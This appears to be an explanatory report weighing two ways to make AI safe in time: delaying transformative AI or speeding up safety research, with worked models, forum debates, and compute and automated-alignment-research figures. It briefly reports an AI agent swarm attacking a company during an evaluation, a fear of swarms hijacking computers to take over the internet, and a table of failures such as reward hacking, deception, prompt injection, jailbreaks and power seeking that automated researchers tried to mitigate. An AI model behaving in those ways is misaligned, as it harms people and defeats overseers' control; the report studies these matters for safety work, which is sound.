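# Delaying transformative AI or speeding up safety research: two ways to meet a deadline

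## What does it mean to treat dangerous AI as a deadline that can move?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It could also cause a catastrophe if its developers had not learned to make it safe. This debate centres on an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which safety research aims to prevent. Alignment researchers try to give models the aims their makers intended, interpretability researchers look inside a model to work out how it produces its answers, and others test models for dangerous behaviour.

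Safety research happens alongside AI development and may not be ready in time. If it is running late, people can make safety research faster or more productive (the research route) or make the dangerous systems arrive later (the delay route). In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues for delay on the grounds that safety progress takes time, and that people who lack the time at one stage of development to make the next stage safe will fail. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, adds that AI systems may come to do most of the alignment research, but that how much time they had would still matter.

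The simplest way to compare the two routes is to treat the arrival of dangerous capability as a deadline. Safety knowledge, the stock of methods for making AI safe, grows month by month. On some date T, AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If the stock has reached the required amount by then, the outcome is good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety researchers produce 1 unit of knowledge a month, dangerous capability is 60 months away, and safety requires 72 units. At that rate, they will have only 60 units when the capability arrives. They can close the gap by producing 1.2 units a month, which gives 72 units by month 60. Or they can continue at the old rate while someone else delays the capability until month 72. They can also combine the two, since 1.1 units a month for 66 months gives 72.6 units.

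Nobody knows the required amount. It might be 40, in which case the researchers needed neither remedy, or 200, in which case both fall far short. That ignorance does not make the two routes pointless. A person who thought every figure from 0 to 120 equally likely would put the chance of success at 50 percent with 60 units and at 60 percent with 72, whichever route supplied the extra 12. The monthly rate is unknown as well. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this the central problem of regulation: nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys, yet a regulator has to write the rules before finding out. (Gan's "development deadline" is a different thing from T. It is a cap on how many months late each advance may come before a rival catches up.)

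### Why the date can move

T is more like the completion date of a building, which depends on the money, the crew and the permits, than the date of an eclipse, which people can predict and prepare for but not change. Economists call a quantity like T endogenous, but this report uses "movable".

T depends partly on compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run AI models. AI companies divide their compute between serving customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research, and compute used for one is unavailable for the others. Investment largely determines how much compute they have to divide. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

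Much of the modelling of 2026 concerns the takeoff period, the stretch from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work. Progress should speed up over this period because each model helps to build the next. Most of these models start from a figure in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios and policy proposals. It has the takeoff period lasting 1.5 years at full speed. The project's staff give that number as an example and say they are highly uncertain about it.

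Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a scenario on this figure and varies how much compute companies put into capability research. A company that puts in half of its compute gets through the takeoff period in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only about four months because of two assumptions. First, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so half the compute still gives about 71 percent of the speed. Second, total compute doubles every six months, so the slower company has more chips when it reaches the later stages than the faster one had.

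Rivalry moves the date much further in the same scenario. Three companies racing one another finish in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend the period to 69 months. Each company gains from arriving before the others but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. These figures come from a model fitted to other people's judgements, and the size of the gap depends heavily on those judgements, but it is less controversial that rivalry shortens the period.

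Law could set the common rule, but so far it has not. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit speed. If governments wanted a limit, Carlsmith expects they could enforce it best through compute, because compute comes from a very specific supply chain. New algorithms are much harder to monitor or prevent, and as they improve, any compute that escapes restriction becomes more powerful.

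Using AI to do AI research also moves T, even if nobody decides to move it. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed gets through the takeoff period in 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half and 3 on the second. After 15 months, an observer who assumed steady progress would expect the second half to take another 15.

Some of this acceleration may already be under way. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September he thought progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried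 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's judgement, but if he is even roughly right, gaining or losing a few months matters a good deal.

### Pausing, pacing and changing the order

People who want a later T disagree about what to ask for. A pause temporarily stops frontier development (work on models more capable than any that exist), while pacing only slows it. People use the terms loosely, and the AI Futures Project counts a pause as the simplest of four ways to pace. But the difference matters to the people involved, and Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

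How much a pause helps also depends on its design. In one version described by the AI Futures Project, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This is easy to check, but it leaves no compute for safety research. In the invented example, a 12-month pause with safety work running at half speed would add 6 units of knowledge instead of 12. The AI Futures Project would prefer to leave room for safety work, but it expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, since most research will probably be a bit of both.

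Differential technological development is an older idea than either route, and concerns the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that guard against the dangers of other technologies. A town that opens its fire station before its fireworks factory follows this advice, and it need not grow more slowly as a result. The delay route and the research route are the two halves of Bostrom's advice.

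Speeding up safety research can also move the deadline, because safety research that makes models more capable brings T forward. In the 60-month example, if the researchers speed up to 1.2 units a month but their findings help the companies reach dangerous capability in month 50, they finish 60 units, the same as without the speedup. Estimates of how much safety research adds to capability in practice are guesses. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that a company spending 25 percent of its compute on published safety research gets as much capability progress from it as from spending another 5 percent directly on capability.

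Carlsmith adds a third task to the two routes, risk evaluation, which means tracking and forecasting how dangerous the next step of development would be. This is how anyone would find out that T is close or that the stock of knowledge is too small. It also explains why he emphasizes having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", as distinct from slowing down today.

### How the debate developed

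Bostrom's two texts treated the order and timing of technologies as a general question about humanity's long-term survival. In 2022, a group of online posts about "buying time" applied it to how AI safety people should spend their careers, arguing that a year's delay gives every researcher an extra year to work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Amodei has since written that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Later that month, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support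 an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, recorded statements of support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all the signatories wanted a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. The American and Chinese governments both objected to Amodei's September essay. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Donald Trump on keeping the American lead over China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson on "fearmongering". At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable"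 but proposed laws to pace development. Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a training delay at Amodei's own company.

### Where the picture is too simple

Danger from AI probably builds up gradually, whereas a single date T implies that the world is safe the day before and in mortal danger the day after. The usual way to describe a gradual buildup is with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, an old boiler may have a 1 percent chance of failing this month and, if it survives, a 1 percent chance of failing next month. Its chance of failing within a year is then about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because each month's 1 percent applies only if the boiler has survived until then.

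If the danger is modelled as a hazard rate instead of a date, safety knowledge is useful even before T, when a shortage of it can lead to harm. How much this differs from a deadline depends on how the danger is spread over time. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which at full speed means the last 3 months out of 18. Danger this concentrated is fairly similar to a deadline. If it were spread evenly over the 18 months, treating it as a deadline would be badly misleading, because most of the danger would have passed before the last few months of safety research paid off. Carlsmith's version, in which developers need enough time at each stage, amounts to a series of smaller deadlines and is probably closer to how companies would experience the danger.

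If the danger is gradual, waiting can also be dangerous. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation, as it does for a family living in a house with faulty wiring. Step risk comes with each advance, however fast people make it, just as climbing a rotten staircase slowly does not reduce the number of stairs. For AI, Gan treats state risk as the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and step risk as the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The invented example has no state risk before T, so an extra month adds no risk. A real delay with fairly dangerous models already running would add exposure, and it helps only if the knowledge gained in the meantime is worth more than that exposure.

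The required amount of knowledge is also a simplification, because safety research can reduce the risk without ever eliminating it. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and a second year would cut it to about 13 percent, but the hazard never reaches zero. Amodei also says that risks can become very small but not precisely zero. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project uses a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an illustration, and notes that the US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

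Even the end of the dangerous period is a modelling choice. Gan stops counting hazard when AI surpasses human experts in every field, assuming that an AI that capable can help align its successors if people still control it. If that assumption is wrong, each new generation of AI has its own deadline.

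## Is a month of delay worth more than a month of extra safety work?

A month of delay gives every safety researcher an extra month, so if there are 300 of them, it is worth about 300 times as much as one person's extra month of research. But nobody knows how many months one person would have to work to produce that delay.

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (November 2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that delay was easy enough to achieve that researchers should change careers to work on it. They recommended that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers work on "buying time" by making AI companies slower or more careful, up from the roughly 20 percent they thought were doing so. They suggested talking to the companies' researchers and leaders about the risks, building tests that might reveal a dangerous model before its release, and showing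 real systems failing in the ways theorists had predicted.

They started from the same multiplication, but also considered when the extra time would come and who would use it. If a company slowed down shortly before the deadline, the field would be larger than today and would know more about the systems it had to make safe. It might also have AI assistants, and they thought a year of alignment research with such assistants could be worth 5 to 10 years without them. They also believed that alignment research depends on a few exceptional people, perhaps more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher, and that a median researcher who delayed the deadline would give those people more time too. They expected side benefits as well, such as more trust between companies and more willingness to pay for safety.

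### How much delay would justify a career

A commenter called Emrik turned the multiplication into a formula in the forum thread under the post. Suppose that n years remain before transformative AI, that p people do safety research, and that each of them does one unit of work a year. Someone who spends all n years on research contributes n units. Someone who delays transformative AI by m years instead gives p researchers m more years each, which is worth m × p units. Buying time is therefore better if

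m × p > n, or m > n/p.

Larsen and colleagues expected AI of roughly human generality within 5 to 15 years. If n is 10 years and p is 300 researchers, n/p is a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. A person who spends a ten-year career buying time has to delay AI by 12 days in total, or about five minutes for each day of the career. Emrik wrote that no single sentence had ever changed their mind so much or so quickly, but later added a note that they had become substantially less optimistic.

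The formula assumes that the 300th researcher is as useful as the first. In practice, people duplicate one another's work, the best problems go first, and coordination takes time. A common way to represent this is to make the field's output proportional to p^a, with a between 0 and 1. At a = 0.5, four times as many researchers do twice as much work. Over n years the field produces p^a × n. One more researcher adds the derivative of that with respect to p, which is a × p^(a−1) × n, while a delay of m years adds p^a × m. Dividing both by p^a gives the new threshold:

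m > a × n/p.

At a = 0.5, this comes to about 6 days. Diminishing returns favour delay because an extra researcher adds less when many are already working, whereas an extra month gives all of them longer to work. The threshold is also lower when less time is left. Without diminishing returns, it is under 4 days if transformative AI is three years away and more than a month if it is thirty years away.

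Differences in talent matter at least as much. Suppose that 3 of the 300 researchers each do the work of 100 ordinary ones, so that the field does the work of 597 ordinary people. An ordinary researcher then needs to gain only about 6 days, even without diminishing returns, while an exceptional one would have to gain about 20 months. Larsen and colleagues similarly advised people with a reasonable chance of being exceptional to stay in research. They admitted that even among the top tenth of junior researchers, it seemed extremely hard to tell who would turn out to be exceptional.

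Thresholds of a few days apply to one person, but the post was advice to a field. If the share of 300 researchers working on buying time rose from 20 percent to 50 percent, the number doing direct safety work would fall from 240 to 150. If all are equally good and returns do not diminish, the remaining 150 would need 16 years to do what 240 would have done in 10, so the 90 who left would have to gain six years between them. That is 24 days each, twice the original threshold, because each departure leaves fewer people to use the extra time. If the three exceptional researchers stay and only ordinary ones leave, two years would be enough. Gaining either two or six years is much harder than gaining 12 days.

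### Can one person produce twelve days?

Another commenter, Linch, found the argument appealing but got a very different answer by calculating what one person could achieve. Linch had heard that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers, and guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI. If someone who buys time can offset the work of only one of those 30,000, then development that would have taken 10 years takes about 10/30,000 of a year longer, or roughly three hours. Three extra hours for each of 300 researchers adds up to a tenth of a year of research. The same person could have done 10 years of research directly, so in this calculation buying time is 100 times worse.

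The two calculations are compatible. Emrik worked out how much delay a career has to produce, and Linch worked out how much it would produce if each person could offset one developer. They disagree about leverage, meaning how many developers one person can offset. A person who offsets L developers produces L × n/30,000 years of delay, which passes the threshold of n/300 when L is more than 100.

Larsen and colleagues evidently thought that much leverage was available. In a footnote, they roughly estimated that an hour of an alignment researcher's time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. Linch's figure amounts to a hundredth of an hour. With Linch's headcounts, their estimate implies that one person can offset 150 to 500 developers. It's hard to put much weight on the estimate, because they gave only the result and said that some of the assumptions were conservative and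 a revision was on the way.

Diminishing returns help less here than they did before. If they apply only to safety research, the required leverage falls from 100 to 50 at a = 0.5. But adding developers also has diminishing returns, and under the same square-root rule, losing one slows progress only half as much, which brings the required leverage back to 100.

Emrik replied to Linch that the number of developers cancels out, because it lowers the chance of success for both kinds of work. This seems right about the threshold, which does not depend on the number of developers, but wrong about the delay a person can expect from offsetting developers one at a time. Linch answered that the two kinds of work also meet different resistance, since the major companies would be glad to have a safety method as easy to install as a free software package, while everyone with a stake in their product,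 a group that grows every year, has a reason to refuse to delay it. Emrik granted the point, but thought that with more developers, a good argument could also reach more people and a well-designed rule could affect more of them.

Max Clarke, also in the thread, suggested counting only the people who set the pace, perhaps 30 in alignment and 3,000 in AI development, which still gives a ratio of 100 to 1. But the other 270 alignment people could leave research at little loss, and each would need to influence only about 11 frontier developers, though Clarke called that a very big if.

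Counting developers may be the wrong approach. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the speed of algorithmic progress as depending on the compute used for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find, with no separate term for researchers. This is a simplifying assumption, which an appendix relaxes. If it is roughly right, persuading a developer to quit gains almost no time, because other developers would keep using the chips for experiments. A small group could gain a lot by persuading a government or a few companies to use less compute for capability research, or by building a test that stops a release. If ten people spent ten years building such a test, it would need to gain about four months to match what they could have done as safety researchers.

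Comparing leveraged delay with a single researcher's ordinary output also somewhat understates the value of research, which can have leverage too. Emrik noted that a good technical idea makes everyone who learns it slightly more efficient, and that the benefit compounds over time, though the idea takes a while to spread. A method that made all 300 researchers 1 percent more productive for ten years would add 30 researcher-years, as much as a delay of 37 days. Another commenter on the post thought it would be easier to double a small research community than to stop many companies from doing something they have strong incentives to do.

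### Advocacy that backfires

The thresholds apply to the expected delay, and some efforts to delay transformative AI will bring it forward. A campaign with a 60 percent chance of delaying it by 30 days and a 40 percent chance of bringing it forward by 30 days has an expected gain of only 6 days. This is below the 12-day threshold, even though the campaign would probably cause a delay.

Habryka, who wrote the longest critical comment on Larsen and colleagues' post, thought many of the proposed efforts would make transformative AI arrive sooner. He argued that people who hear how powerful AI is going to be mostly become more interested in building it, so as to have a say in how others use it. He thought that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence over them had mainly sped up those companies' work. He also worried that campaigning would tempt the safety community to exaggerate,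 and that a community that spends most of its time persuading others may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Habryka still called buying time one of the best candidates for his own work, but the idea of 10,000 people attempting it frightened him.

Clarke similarly argued that failed alignment research does about as much harm as a career in web development, whereas a clumsy attempt at persuasion may gain no time and also make machine-learning researchers less willing to cooperate with the next person who asks. RobertM, another commenter, doubted that research was so much safer, because quite a few capability advances had come from work meant to help alignment. He gave OpenAI as the obvious example, though he noted that people disagree about it. If he is right, research needs an expected-value calculation too.

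Few people may be suited to the work, either. Jan Kulveit wrote in the forum thread that anyone the post could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for ambitious attempts at buying time. He saw the post as a reinvention of AI governance by people who hadn't spoken to those already working on it, which he considered a bad sign in people hoping to solve coordination problems. He thought an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one could easily do harm.

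The three authors' follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and advised people to get in touch before trying anything risky. It estimated that one or two very competent teams would be enough to organise meetings between safety researchers and the companies, while five or more could usefully demonstrate failures in existing models. It directed most newcomers to the projects with the smallest downside, such as finding flaws in safety proposals that companies planned to rely on. One commenter was more pessimistic, and thought that about half of the ideas on the list would do net harm if people carried them out badly, as they probably would. The commenter thought people could best pursue the other half by joining safety and governance teams inside the companies. The case for one well-placed person buying time is therefore much stronger than the case for sending half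 the field to do it.

### Work that extra people cannot speed up

Some research can be divided among people working at the same time, but some consists of steps that have to follow one another, so adding people doesn't shorten it proportionally. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this distinction to AI safety in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was criticising a defence he kept hearing from researchers, that their work advances capability but advances alignment more, so it does good on balance.

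He used a toy model in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces, each made up of 25 years of steps that must be done in order, so the whole job takes at least 25 years however many people join. If powerful AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leaves 24, and the project fails even if that research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

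Soares expected theory to be the most serial part. One of his examples was Einstein's general relativity, the sort of work that requires a researcher to retreat for years and rebuild the basic concepts. Work that stays close to observing how current models behave is easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once. His argument makes calendar time more valuable, and therefore makes it worse for safety research to use that time up, though he was not advising anyone to become an advocate.

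In the earlier formula, fully serial work has a = 0, so an extra researcher adds nothing and the threshold for delay falls to zero. This can make delay look better than it is, because the formula counts all progress as valuable, even if the work is never finished. In Soares's model, with 10 years left and a 25-year sequence to complete, neither a 12-day delay nor another 100 researchers would help, and the delay would have to last at least 15 years. So if alignment does need decades of sequential theory, extra staff cannot get it finished in time, and neither can most realistic delays.

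Several people replied that a month of delay might not be worth more. One pointed out that Soares took almost all his examples from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Another thought that developers might manage with practical alignment methods that worked for models slightly more capable than the current ones, and then use those models to improve the methods for the next generation. This would work only if the methods stayed ahead of capability, which would probably take some coordination to hold back models that nobody knew how to align. A defender of Soares answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew even in principle what solving it would involve, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody did. *How to parallelize inherently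 serial theory work* is a discussion thread for people who accept Soares's premise and are looking for ways around it.

The disagreement matters more now that AI systems may soon supply most of the researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that the usual growth models wrongly assume that technology can advance as fast as one likes with enough researchers. His counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. At any moment, there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use. Better tools for dividing and combining their work raise that limit, but researchers have to invent those tools too.

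Trammell finds two such limits in AI research. First, many of the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers would have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. He expects them to coordinate more easily than people do, since copies of one model can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Easier coordination could raise the second limit a great deal, but only once.

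Trammell is writing about capability research, but the same limits should apply to AI systems doing safety research. Once a company has more of them than it can usefully employ, another million achieves nothing, while another month still helps. But the same limits would also slow capability research, which would push the deadline back without any campaign for delay. Which effect is bigger depends on whether safety work or capability work is easier to divide up, and Trammell says that how well AI research can be parallelized has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. A similar experiment with a safety task would give a first estimate of a, which is currently a guess.

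### When an hour of safety work is worth most

Emrik's formula gives an hour of research the same value whether it comes ten years before the deadline or in the last week. The philosopher Toby Ord had already explained why it shouldn't in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People can't see distant dangers clearly, so they may spend years on the wrong danger, the wrong part of it, or work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

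The case for delay is stronger if safety work is worth more per hour close to the deadline, because a delay adds hours at the end. If a researcher's ten years of work are worth on average half as much per hour as work done just before the deadline, the threshold drops from 12 days to 6.

Ord also listed kinds of work that are worth more when done early, including changing direction, improving one's own skills or an organisation's, and building a movement, since recruitment can grow exponentially for a time. He thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Someone who kept up that rate for ten years would add 1,000 researcher-years, and a person working on delay would have to gain more than three years to match that. Nobody could keep it up indefinitely, because recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and Ord warned that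 growing too fast could change a movement's values or cause it to collapse.

Ord's last reason for starting early was serial depth, which Soares later made central, but Ord was less certain about it than about anything else on his list. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, compared with 25 in Soares's model. If Ord's timescale is closer to the truth, a delay of a year or two might be enough to complete a sequence of research that would otherwise come too late.

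When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he advised people to spend the next decade mostly on growth and on choosing a direction, and to leave most of the specific research for later. The AI Futures Project's takeoff period lasts 18 months, so a recruit who needs two years of training would arrive after it ends. By Ord's reasoning, a short deadline makes direct research relatively more valuable, while a long delay would make recruitment and training worthwhile again.

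The best way to divide people between these tasks depends on when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody knows. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date, and that this matters even more for the community's overall mix of work than for any one person's choice. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if transformative AI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work doing best towards the short end of that range. It also considers how good the future would be if humanity kept control. It says more time would help society prepare for the other problems that rapid AI progress brings, but would also make authoritarian countries likely to control more of the future. A formula that counts only researcher-years leaves out both effects.

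## How far can safety research be sped up?

In the 60-month example, safety researchers could meet the deadline without delaying transformative AI if they worked a fifth faster. They might do this with more people, money or compute, or with help from AI systems, though some of these are much easier to get than others.

### People and money

Linch's 2022 count of 300 alignment researchers was hearsay, and the field has grown since, but the figure is good enough to illustrate the effect of hiring. Under the square-root rule, raising output by 20 percent takes 44 percent more staff, or 432 researchers instead of 300.

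The wages would be affordable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. That is about $300,000 for a year of full-time work, so the extra 132 people would cost roughly $40 million a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 million about every nine hours.

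Suitable people are harder to find. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is what limits progress in alignment, and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Experience also takes time to acquire. The people Chen and colleagues hired had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety.

### Compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reported that about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research went to safety. The figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. Safety included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). In research led by AI agents, safety's share was 12 percent.

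Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which makes both figures conservative. But Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6 percent is based on best-effort labels, and one week may not be typical. The 6 percent is also a share of research compute only, so safety's share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers, must be smaller.

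A small share of a very large budget is still a lot of money. If half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million a quarter, enough to pay 4,000 researchers at the rate above. A small share also doesn't prove that safety research is neglected, since it usually needs less compute than training the largest models.

Others have promised or asked for much more. In July 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 percent of the total by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Also in 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua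 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than alignment.

Extra compute would probably have diminishing returns, though nobody knows how steep they are. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because companies learn from studying the models they already have in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If that share becomes k times as large, safety research runs at

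½ + ½√k

times its usual speed. Doubling the share gives a speed of 1.21, which would be just enough in the 60-month example. Going from 6 percent to a third gives 1.68, and doubling the speed takes nine times the share. Even at the largest share Gan allows, 70 percent of all compute instead of the usual 5, safety research would be only 2.4 times as fast.

In Gan's scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Gan calculates that raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent, by reducing the share for customers and without delaying capability, would make learning 36 percent faster and lower the chance to 58 percent. That is a large reduction for the research route alone, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

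### What automated researchers have done

AI labour could grow much faster than the number of trained researchers. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models that already help to build their successors could also speed up alignment research. Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, made language models flatter users less and resist some attempts to get round their safety training.

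In April 2026, Anthropic had nine AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week.

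Chen and colleagues' experiment followed in August and covered many more kinds of failure. For each of ten failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open model. An agent would read a survey of earlier methods, propose one of its own and write it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. The agents posted their scores to a shared forum, built on one another's attempts and continued for up to 48 hours.

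For each failure, they had to improve the model's scores on three to five standard tests, or benchmarks. The last column of this table shows what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
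| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its output | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
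| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to 100 that it closes, so raising a model from 40 to 70 counts as 50 percent. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. A method that closes 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 4 percent on a third scores 22 percent overall, whereas an ordinary average would give 35. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

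The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model. For every failure, the top method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had not known about. The best methods mostly held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model over several turns of awkward conversation.

### The comparison with human researchers

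Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

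On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85 percent of the gap when averaged over several runs, with the average human idea, which closed 20 percent. The difference is much smaller when the best of each are compared. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 68 percent.

The humans also had only one attempt each, with no chance to see a score and try again. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. The geometric mean makes a single attempt especially risky, because an idea that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents needed several hours to overtake the best human idea on most failures, so their advantage probably came from trying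 many things quickly. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans then refine those methods.

Trying many things quickly is still valuable, and it is cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trains on, so five agents can work for two days for less than the $1,200 a human earns in eight hours. Thirty further runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which they chose their own direction. But the agents that chose their own direction had still read the human literature. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature review lowered the best score from 29 to 21 percent, though this compared one run with the review to one without it.

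### Problems without a good test

Deception and sycophancy are easy to study in this way because tests for them already exist. Two of the harder problems in alignment are supervising a model that is better than its supervisors at the task, and finding out what a model knows when it has no reason to reveal it. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to problems like these, where progress is hard to judge. Other failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

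A benchmark can also miss the danger it is meant to detect. A model that learns to give honest answers in a test may still deceive people when it has something to gain, and the experiment used only tests and simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive the extensive trial-and-error training that usually follows.

Slow experiments are another difficulty. The agents could make so many attempts because each took about half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If one test took two days, five agents would make only five attempts in the time the experiment allowed, instead of 150 or more. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, but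 that would be another research project with an uncertain result.

### Will the findings hold for stronger models?

Safety knowledge counts towards the deadline only if it applies to the system that is dangerous. Suppose a fifth of what researchers learn from today's models is useless for that system. They would then need to learn 90 units to have 72 that apply. To do that in 60 months, they would have to work 50 percent faster instead of 20 percent.

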